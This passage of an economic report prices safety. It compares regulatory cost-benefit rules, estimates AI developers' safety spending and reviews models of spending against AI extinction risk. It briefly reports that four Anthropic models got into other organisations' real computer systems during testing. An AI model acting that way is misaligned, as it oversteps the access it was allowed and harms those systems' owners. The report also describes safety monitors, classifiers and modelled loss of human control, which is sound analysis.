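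The test shifts the balance toward safety. Measure D from the earlier examples costs $40 million and averts 2 expected deaths. With a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $20 million, so D fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, to avoid adopting D, the developer would have to show that a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. If the regulator drew the line at three times the benefit, the developer would have to adopt D. For a given multiple, the test works like an ordinary test with a higher cutoff, here $30 million per expected death averted. British regulators generally expect a larger multiple where the risk is greater, so there isn't one cutoff for every case.

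The HSE combines this test with limits on the total risk a person faces. Above an upper limit, the risk is normally unacceptable, and the operator must reduce it or stop the activity, whatever the cost. In the middle band, the operator may continue once it has reduced the risk to the point where the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the lowest band, regulators don't usually press for further reductions, but the operator must still take reasonable precautions.

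The upper limit stops a company from exposing a few workers to a very high risk because protecting them is expensive, which pure cost-benefit reasoning would allow. The lowest band avoids arguments over trivial risks. The price placed on harm matters most in the middle band. The IMO uses the same approach, and Germany and IACS report that researchers have placed most shipping risks in the middle band, though nobody has verified this for every type of ship.

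Britain and the United States also differ in who bears the burden of proof. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, British nuclear operators must submit a written safety case showing that any further reduction in risk would be disproportionately costly. In the United States, the NRC must justify most new requirements for existing plants. When nobody knows how well a precaution works, a British operator has trouble justifying a refusal to adopt it, while the NRC has trouble justifying an order to require it, so the two countries could end up with different precautions even if they put the same price on harm.

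### Limits that ignore cost

Under safety guidance for American airliners, any catastrophic system failure should have a probability below about one in a billion per flight-hour. US rules likewise cap the risk that each rocket launch may pose to the public.

An airliner system might have a 2-in-a-billion chance per hour of a failure that would kill all 150 people aboard, in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year. A backup that halves the chance averts 0.000000001 × 10,000,000 × 150 = 1.5 expected deaths a year. If the backup costs $3 million a year, the price is $2 million per death. If it costs $300 million a year, the price is $200 million per death, and the manufacturer still has to install it or redesign the system. Once the system meets the limit, the limit doesn't require another backup, even one that would avert deaths for $10,000 each.

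Nuclear regulators also use ceilings. Behrens and Özcan give American limits of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on the chance of core damage and 1 in a million on the chance of a large release of radioactive material. France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter. Neither country is necessarily wrong, but their reactors could have very different marginal prices on safety, and those prices would have to be calculated.

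### Comparing prices across many rules

The cost of saving a year of life varies enormously between safety measures. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared this cost for American measures ranging from medical treatments to pollution controls. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost many thousands of times as much as the typical measure for each year of life saved. Controls on toxic substances were generally far more expensive than medical care.

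If these estimates are even roughly right, the United States could save more lives for the same money by moving it from the expensive measures to the cheap ones. But the money for the two often comes from different sources, so no longer requiring a chemical company to install a filter wouldn't by itself give a hospital more to spend.

The ranking also depends on whether analysts count deaths or years of life. A measure that costs $5 million per death averted costs $125,000 per year of life if it saves people with 40 years left to live, and $500,000 if they have 10. Measures against cancer tend to look worse when analysts count years, because cancer mostly kills older people. The IMO converts between the two by dividing by 35, which turns the proposed $4.35 million for injuries and ill health into about $124,000 per year of healthy life.

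In 1986, the economist John Morrall compared federal regulations by cost per death averted, and he updated the comparison in later work. His figures also varied enormously, and critics regularly used them to argue that American regulation was irrational. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that some of the most expensive rules on Morrall's list had never taken effect, and that he had replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future deaths.

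The discounting alone can greatly raise a rule's apparent cost per death averted. If a rule prevents exposure to a chemical today and so prevents a cancer death in 30 years, a discount rate of 10% a year makes that death count as about one-seventeenth of a death now, and a cost of $5 million per death averted appears to be about $87 million. Some discounting may be reasonable, since money not spent today could earn a return and pay for more safety later. But a reader who saw only the $87 million would probably blame the regulator, when most of the figure comes from the discount rate. Heinzerling's objections make the top of Morrall's list unreliable, but they don't show that prices are similar across rules. The EPA's own estimates for asbestos, which Van Houtven and Cropper used, differed more than tenfold between products.

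### When a safety rule costs lives

Randall Lutter, Morrall and W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1999 that a rule can cause more deaths than it prevents if it is expensive enough. People pay for every rule through higher prices or lower wages. Poorer people tend to be less healthy, partly because they spend less on safety and medical care and partly because of habits such as smoking. A rule that takes enough money from enough people should therefore cause some deaths.

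Suppose a rule costs C dollars and directly averts H expected deaths, and every W dollars of lost income causes one death. Then:

net deaths averted = H − C/W

The rule saves lives on balance only if C/H is less than W. If W were $20 million, an assumed figure for illustration, a rule that costs $100 million and averts 4 deaths would also cause 5, a net increase of one death. The argument produces a cutoff without putting a price on a life, so it appeals to people who find such prices offensive. W should normally be higher than the VSL, because people spend most of their extra income on things other than staying alive, so a rule that passes this test may still be a poor use of money.

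W is hard to estimate. Poor health also reduces people's incomes, so a simple comparison of rich and poor exaggerates how many deaths a loss of income causes. The money spent on a safety rule also becomes income for whoever makes the equipment. The number of deaths also depends on who pays. A $40 million AI safety measure will probably cause fewer deaths if it reduces the returns of wealthy shareholders than if it raises the price of food. For an AI developer, the argument would be stronger if a precaution delayed a model that would save lives, because the deaths caused by the delay wouldn't depend on the link between income and health.

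### What doesn't carry over to AI

These industries can estimate H, the harm a measure averts, much better than AI developers can. Ship accidents are recorded, although Germany and IACS note that some go unreported and that historical figures therefore tend to understate the risk. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to estimate from records, so analysts combine the failure rates of individual parts into an estimate for the whole plant. The NRC can then convert the expected dose into deaths. AI safety has no equivalent of the person-rem. A developer can measure how often its filter blocks dangerous requests, but there is no accepted figure for converting blocked requests into deaths averted.

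AI also changes faster than ships or reactors. A valve may work much the same way for 30 years, and a study of bulk carriers remains useful while similar ships are at sea. Even so, Germany and IACS would have analysts check whether recent changes in design or operation have made old accident data misleading. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so its evidence about a safeguard may come from models that few customers still use. The price on a death could stay the same from one model to the next, but the developer would have to keep re-estimating H.

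The size of the possible loss also matters. A ship accident can't kill many more people than are aboard or nearby, and the top category on the IMO's example severity scale is equivalent to ten deaths. Germany and IACS propose extending the scale for larger accidents and warn analysts not to discard catastrophic events just because they are extremely rare. A reactor accident can affect far more people, but the amount of radioactive material in the plant limits the damage. Nobody has established a comparable limit for advanced AI, so its worst case may lie far outside the small risks for which a VSL is defined.

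In other industries, the company that benefits from a risk doesn't usually decide alone how much risk is acceptable. In the four industries Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation), government agencies commonly set the acceptable level, companies must show that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has a group of experts to review the safety studies it receives. Behrens and Özcan found that AI, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves, with government oversight based mostly on voluntary commitments. An AI developer that sets its own price on harm, estimates its own risks and keeps its calculations private can make almost any precaution look too expensive, even if the price it announces is high.

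## What do AI developers spend on safety, and what price does that imply?

AI developers disclose only parts of their safety spending. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week. OpenAI promised safety a share of its compute in 2023 and reported the overhead of a new monitoring system in 2026. Outsiders have also tried to count safety staff. The percentages have different denominators, so ranking the companies by them would be misleading.

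### Shares of compute

The most informative figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Soni reports that safety's share of research compute in the July sample week was 6% overall and 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

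That counting rule could greatly affect the share a company reports. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to pure safety work and another 10% to work that serves safety and capabilities equally, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6%. A company that counted half of the shared work would report 11%, and one that counted all of it would report 16%. The line between safety and capability work is likely to blur further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, so a company might describe much of its capability work as preparation for safety.

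The 6% also presumably excludes the filters that run on customers' requests, because it covers only research. Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A single week may also be unusual, since a large training run would lower the share even if the safety researchers' work didn't change. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would at least make it harder to choose a week that makes the share look high.

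OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team trying to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though the team never came close to using 20%.

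The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the terms were vague. Quartz reports that, according to one person, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. The pledge also covered only the compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 5% of the original amount would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year, and 20% would be 2.5%. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that figure is a share of the compute secured by mid-2023, the team got less than it was due in the first year, even if the pledge meant only 5% a year.

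Outsiders could calculate an upper limit on OpenAI's implied price from those refusals if they knew what the chips would have cost and how much risk the experiments would have removed.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, a figure unrelated to its earlier 20% pledge. The 20% is relative to the compute the monitored work already uses, and it varies a lot with the type of work, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to AI agents to investigate. OpenAI requires this monitoring for its more capable models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and during tests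 in which the model can use tools. If the monitored work took 30% of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would take another 6%.

Other disclosures give total research spending without separating out safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and that Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. Gan also cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share, though "ethical use" probably covers work that Anthropic's count leaves out.

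Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make such figures comparable. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload and publish the totals by type of use. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but they think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They also propose rules for deciding which research counts as capability work.

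### Staff counts

The best-known estimate of safety staffing is a rough count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

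Glass.ai's count could be too high or too low. It included people with generic job titles, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programmes, who are paid for reporting flaws. It also missed anyone whose safety work leaves no public trace. Three of the companies said the count was too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI.

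The count suggests that safety specialists were a small minority, but it isn't good enough to calculate a price. It also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, nearly half of Glass.ai's estimate for all four companies together. Dividing 119 by 5,300 would combine figures from different dates.

### From a share to a sum of money

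Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to turn the 6% into dollars, at least roughly. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that served paying customers, Gan calculates, so at least 73% went to everything else. If 6% of that remainder was safety work, the yearly figure is:

$8.95 billion × 2 × 0.73 × 0.06 = $0.78 billion

Anthropic's safety compute comes to roughly $0.8 billion a year. The compute bill comes from Anthropic's accounts and the 6% safety share from its own measurement, but combining them takes several assumptions. The 73% of the bill counted as research includes free users and internal use, which aren't research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts up to $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research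 and internal use. On that base, safety compute comes to about $0.7 billion a year. The calculation also assumes that one July week is typical of a year and that a chip-hour of safety work costs as much as any other. Doubling the first-half bill probably understates 2026, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing fast.

Salaries would add another $119 million a year if each of the 119 people Glass.ai found cost $1 million, an assumed figure. If Anthropic is right that the true headcount is much higher, staff might cost as much as the compute.

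A larger correction is for the revenue the compute could have earned. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. If the safety compute had served customers at that average rate instead, it would have brought in about $5.5 billion a year. Additional customers would probably bring in less per dollar spent than the average, so the true figure is likely lower.

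Safety compute might instead displace capability research, which would delay AI progress. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to advance from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, with half of all compute going to capability research. Each percentage point of compute moved from that research to safety adds 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay is smaller when research already has a larger share. Gan concludes that a company with more than about 64% of its compute in research should take extra safety compute from research instead of from customers. Anthropic's figure is 73%, but it includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

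### What the money would have to achieve

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, spending $0.8 billion a year is worthwhile if it averts at least 80 expected deaths. That is equivalent to lowering the chance that all 8.2 billion people die by about 1 in 100 million. If the real cost is $5.5 billion in lost revenue, the break-even reduction is about 1 in 15 million.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's safety research lowers the chance of human extinction. The price depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

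| Assumed cut in the chance of everyone dying, for $0.8 billion | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.2 | $98 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | $9.8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $980,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $98,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $980 |
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | $9.80 |

If Anthropic spends the money, its implied price is at least the figure in the last column, and if it declines to spend the same sum again, its implied price is at most that figure. For example, if a second $0.8 billion would lower the chance of everyone dying by 1 in a million, a company that declined to spend it would be pricing a life below $100,000, about a hundredth of the value American regulators use. If the company believed the reduction would be only 1 in a billion, declining would be consistent with any price up to $98 million.

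A second $0.8 billion would probably reduce risk less than the first. Researchers start with the experiments they think most promising, and doubling a team's chips would help little if the team is short of people or ideas. Extra spending could therefore achieve much less than existing spending, even if the existing spending is extremely valuable.

How plausible a risk reduction of 1 in a million sounds depends on how large the risk is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). If someone thought the risk was 10%, a cut of 1 in a million would remove only one part in 100,000 of it, which seems a modest goal for $0.8 billion. But no amount of research could achieve that cut if the whole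 risk were only 1 in 10 million, because the cut would be larger than the risk.

Gan's model starts with 5% of all compute going to safety, slightly more than Anthropic's share of about 4%, and a 75% chance of permanently losing human control over AI. Raising the safety share to about 15%, by taking compute from customer use, lowers that chance to 58%. If losing control killed everyone, the change would avert about 1.4 billion expected deaths, so even at a cost of $10 billion the price would be about $7 per death averted. The assumed reduction in risk is more than 10 million times as large as the reduction needed for Anthropic's present spending to break even. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk, and they shouldn't be treated as evidence that safety research works this well.

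### Cheaper classifiers

Looking at single decisions avoids some of these problems, because an outsider can at least say what the developer paid for. The clearest cost figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version from early 2026 added about 1% to compute and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

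Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, a rate of $4.76 billion a year. Assuming the classifiers ran on all of that traffic, the old version would cost about $1.1 billion a year and the new one about $48 million. To justify that cost at a $10 million VSL, the old version would have to avert 113 expected deaths a year and the new one about 5. For an attack that would kill a million people, that means lowering the yearly probability by about 1 in 9,000 with the old version and about 1 in 200,000 with the new one.

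As safeguards become more efficient, a developer's decision to use one reveals less about the most it would spend. Running the classifier at 1% compute overhead shows only that Anthropic will accept that much. It might have accepted 24 times as much for the same protection. An outsider would learn more from how Anthropic used the compute it saved.

Mistaken refusals are a bigger burden than compute for some customers. If biologists sent 0.5% of all requests and received all of the mistaken refusals, an average refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers blocked one in ten of their requests. The 0.05% figure also predates the very broad biology classifier that Anthropic launched with Fable 5. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's classifiers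 are and that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. He calls the mistaken refusals "very painful" but gives no figure for lost sales.

Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least twice the estimate for a whole year of safety compute. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would cost it some of that revenue. But the figure covers violations of commercial terms as well as dangerous uses, and an outsider can't calculate a price on harm without knowing how much came from dangerous customers.

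### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to a limited set of partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that simply releasing the model would have made more economic sense.

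Nobody outside the company knows how much money that was. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so four months brought in about $10.9 billion. Waiting cost about $1.1 billion if a general release would have raised revenue by 10%, or about $110 million if it would have raised revenue by 1%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a company without enough chips for its existing customers can't easily profit from new demand and might have had to take compute from one paying customer to serve another. But the loss could be larger if rivals used those months to win customers and then kept them.

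Much of the harm from hacking is financial, so it makes sense to measure it in dollars. If waiting cost $1.1 billion, it was worth it for society as long as it averted more than that in expected damage, including damage to hospitals and other services that lives depend on. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. That is a benefit, but nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks it prevented.

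Amodei also had good reason to emphasise the cost, because he was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list had a substantial cost but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic could also have lost customers and faced lawsuits if a large hacking incident had been traced to its model, so the lost sales overstate what it gave up by waiting.

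### Delayed training

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed training in 2026. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also suspended some hacking tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models got into other organisations' real computer systems during testing.

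Only the length of the delay is known, so its cost in dollars has to be estimated. Anthropic says all its work shares one pool of compute, so it could probably use the chips reserved for the new model for other work in the meantime. The main loss is then the revenue the model would have earned if released earlier. At third-quarter revenue of about $5.6 billion a month, each month of delay to a model that raised sales by 10% would lose about $560 million. The engineers may have made up some of the time later, which would make the loss smaller.

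Anthropic delayed the training to better protect the model and other trade secrets from theft. Theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of criminals or a hostile government, but it would also give away an asset worth billions of dollars. If the better security was worth more to Anthropic's business than the delay cost, the decision doesn't set a lower limit on the price Anthropic puts on catastrophic harm.

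Altman cited AI safety when he decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, but falling share prices that autumn led other companies to postpone their listings too, so safety may have been only part of the reason.

OpenAI's training pauses look more costly. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. If OpenAI expected that model to earn $1 billion a month in profit, and believed a three-month hold would lower the chance of everyone dying by 1 in a million, the hold would imply a price of at least $370,000 per life. With a reduction of only 1 in 100 million, the price would be at least $37 million. The profit, the length of the hold and the risk reductions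 are hypothetical, and the calculation also assumes that OpenAI had the chips for the run and would otherwise have started it on time.

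## What does an ordinary price on a life imply for a global catastrophe?

At a value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk that everyone in the United States dies would be worth more than the country produces in a year. Several economists and philosophers have used this kind of calculation to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Their figures range from about 0.1% of national income a year to more than 90% of consumption.

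### Covid and the $100,000 figure

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity while trying to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI over the next decade or so is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

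The comparison is loose, and Jones admits that 4% may not have been the right amount. An earlier paper by Jones and two colleagues calculated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% mortality rate. Covid precautions also protected the people who took them, as the economist Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, but nobody can avoid extinction by staying home.

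Jones then uses a VSL of $10 million, which values eliminating a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, compared with GDP of about $85,000 per person. The $10 million covers perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so people wouldn't have to pay the $100,000 out of a single year's income. If the risk is 10 to 20 years away, Jones reckons that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. These figures value complete protection, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

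### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, humanity either goes extinct, with probability δ(x), or survives. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, from consuming c, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. Spending is optimal when the last dollar does as much good either way:

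u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in extinction risk from one more dollar of safety, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to fill with numbers:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L

The share of income spent on safety is s. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, which is about 180 if the life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption at $56,000. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1% for the risk, so s is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

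To get more exact answers, Jones assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also assumes in the baseline that the danger arrives after ten years and that future generations' welfare has no weight.

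| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
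| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Spending is highest when safety measures are moderately effective, because money spent on measures that hardly work is wasted and measures that work very well need less of it.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2% and a VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to make spending nothing the best choice. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

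Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he couldn't give an exact figure. He has since taken leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The paper dates from March 2025, before the move.

### What a year's GDP buys

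The baseline result is hard to reconcile with a $10 million VSL. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which achieve the most, cost about $25 million per expected American death averted, so a government with a $10 million cutoff would spend nothing.

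The model's optimal spending is still 15.8%, apparently because of a mismatch in units. The calculation includes ten years of spending when estimating the fall in risk, but compares only one year of that cost with the value of life. With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same formula, so with the full cost included, the optimum would be zero in much more than a third of runs.

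This doesn't refute the simpler argument. Removing a 1% risk would still be worth $100,000 to each American, or $34 trillion in total. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. To break even at a $10 million VSL, that spending has to avert 10,000 expected American deaths, which means removing about 1/340 of a 1% extinction risk. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would avert only about 4,000, but many safety researchers would probably expect $100 billion to avert far more.

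The cost per death averted also depends on whose lives are counted. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so if American spending protected everyone equally, the cost per expected death averted would be about $1 million for the first dollars spent, instead of $25 million. That is well below the VSL, though a government that counts only its own citizens would ignore most of the benefit.

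### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary American cost-benefit rules to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley calculate from these that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

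They propose a set of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, this would avert 181,500 expected American deaths. They use a low VSL of $7 million and a high discount rate of 7%, and assume all the costs come first and all the benefits ten years later. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

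The undiscounted cost is about $2.2 million per expected American death averted. Jones's baseline is roughly ten times as expensive, although it starts from a similar risk, because Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to achieve more than ten times as much. They defend their risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that differ from ours only in ways our evidence can't settle. They find it plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. Their best guess is 5 in 1,000, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

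Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics, and part of the case for that spending doesn't depend on speculation. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic precautions cost. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much this spending alone would reduce the risk, so their calculation supports a package that includes AI safety but doesn't show how much to spend on AI safety itself.

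### Growiec and Prettner's much larger figures

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would pay to eliminate the risk from AI. In their main example, AI takes over the economy and makes it grow by 30% a year, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove that chance. If there were also a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up 94%.

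Such sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because the economy in the example grows so fast. People who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years, and would then become vastly richer. These figures are the most the planner would give up for guaranteed safety. They don't show how much a government should spend on research that might reduce the risk slightly.

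Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for the growth. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. Utility has an upper limit if the curvature is above 1, so there is much less to gain from a gamble on growth.

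Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, illustrates the effect with AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. With a curvature of 1, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, even people with a curvature of 1 shouldn't start using it.

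Jones makes an exception for AI that also saves lives. If it halved ordinary mortality, even people whose utility has a curvature of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who cares only about their own survival considers death from AI no worse than death from cancer.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction with a curvature of 1, but only 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5. Much of that drop comes from an implicit price on life. Their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than being dead. They may have measured consumption in dollars and set that level at $1 a year. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's 2023 paper. Using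 six in the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 16%, so the 0.28% doesn't follow from an ordinary VSL.

The 87.5% figure is more robust because it uses a curvature of 1, where the minimum matters much less. With Jones's value for a year of life, it would fall only to about 80%.

Economists disagree about the right curvature. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which they say most studies of individual risk-taking support. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari infers a curvature of 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the VSL rises with income. People with a curvature that low would take much larger gambles for the sake of growth.

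In Jones's 2025 model, unlike in Growiec and Prettner's, a higher curvature slightly lowers the best amount to spend on safety. Jones holds the VSL at $10 million whatever the curvature, so a higher curvature only makes it more painful to give up consumption now. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it also makes life itself far more valuable.

### How large is the risk?

Jones's baseline of 1% for existential risk is below most published expert estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In Jones's model, with the full ten years of cost included, the United States should spend nothing if the risk is 1% and about 8% of GDP if it is 5%.

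The survey is weak evidence for an argument that relies on it so heavily. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly. Lashkari quotes a complaint from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. The respondents may know a great deal about AI, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

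### Counting future generations

These arguments don't depend on counting people who haven't been born, but including them raises all the figures. Jones considers one future generation the size of the present population. Because its members would live whole lives, while the average American alive now is about 40, Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a living person. This triples the loss from extinction, as if the VSL had risen from $10 million to $30 million.

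There is no obvious reason to stop at one generation. Counting a hundred generations the same way would make extinction 201 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and a $10 million VSL would be equivalent to one of about $2 billion. If the number of future people has no upper limit, the expected loss has none either.

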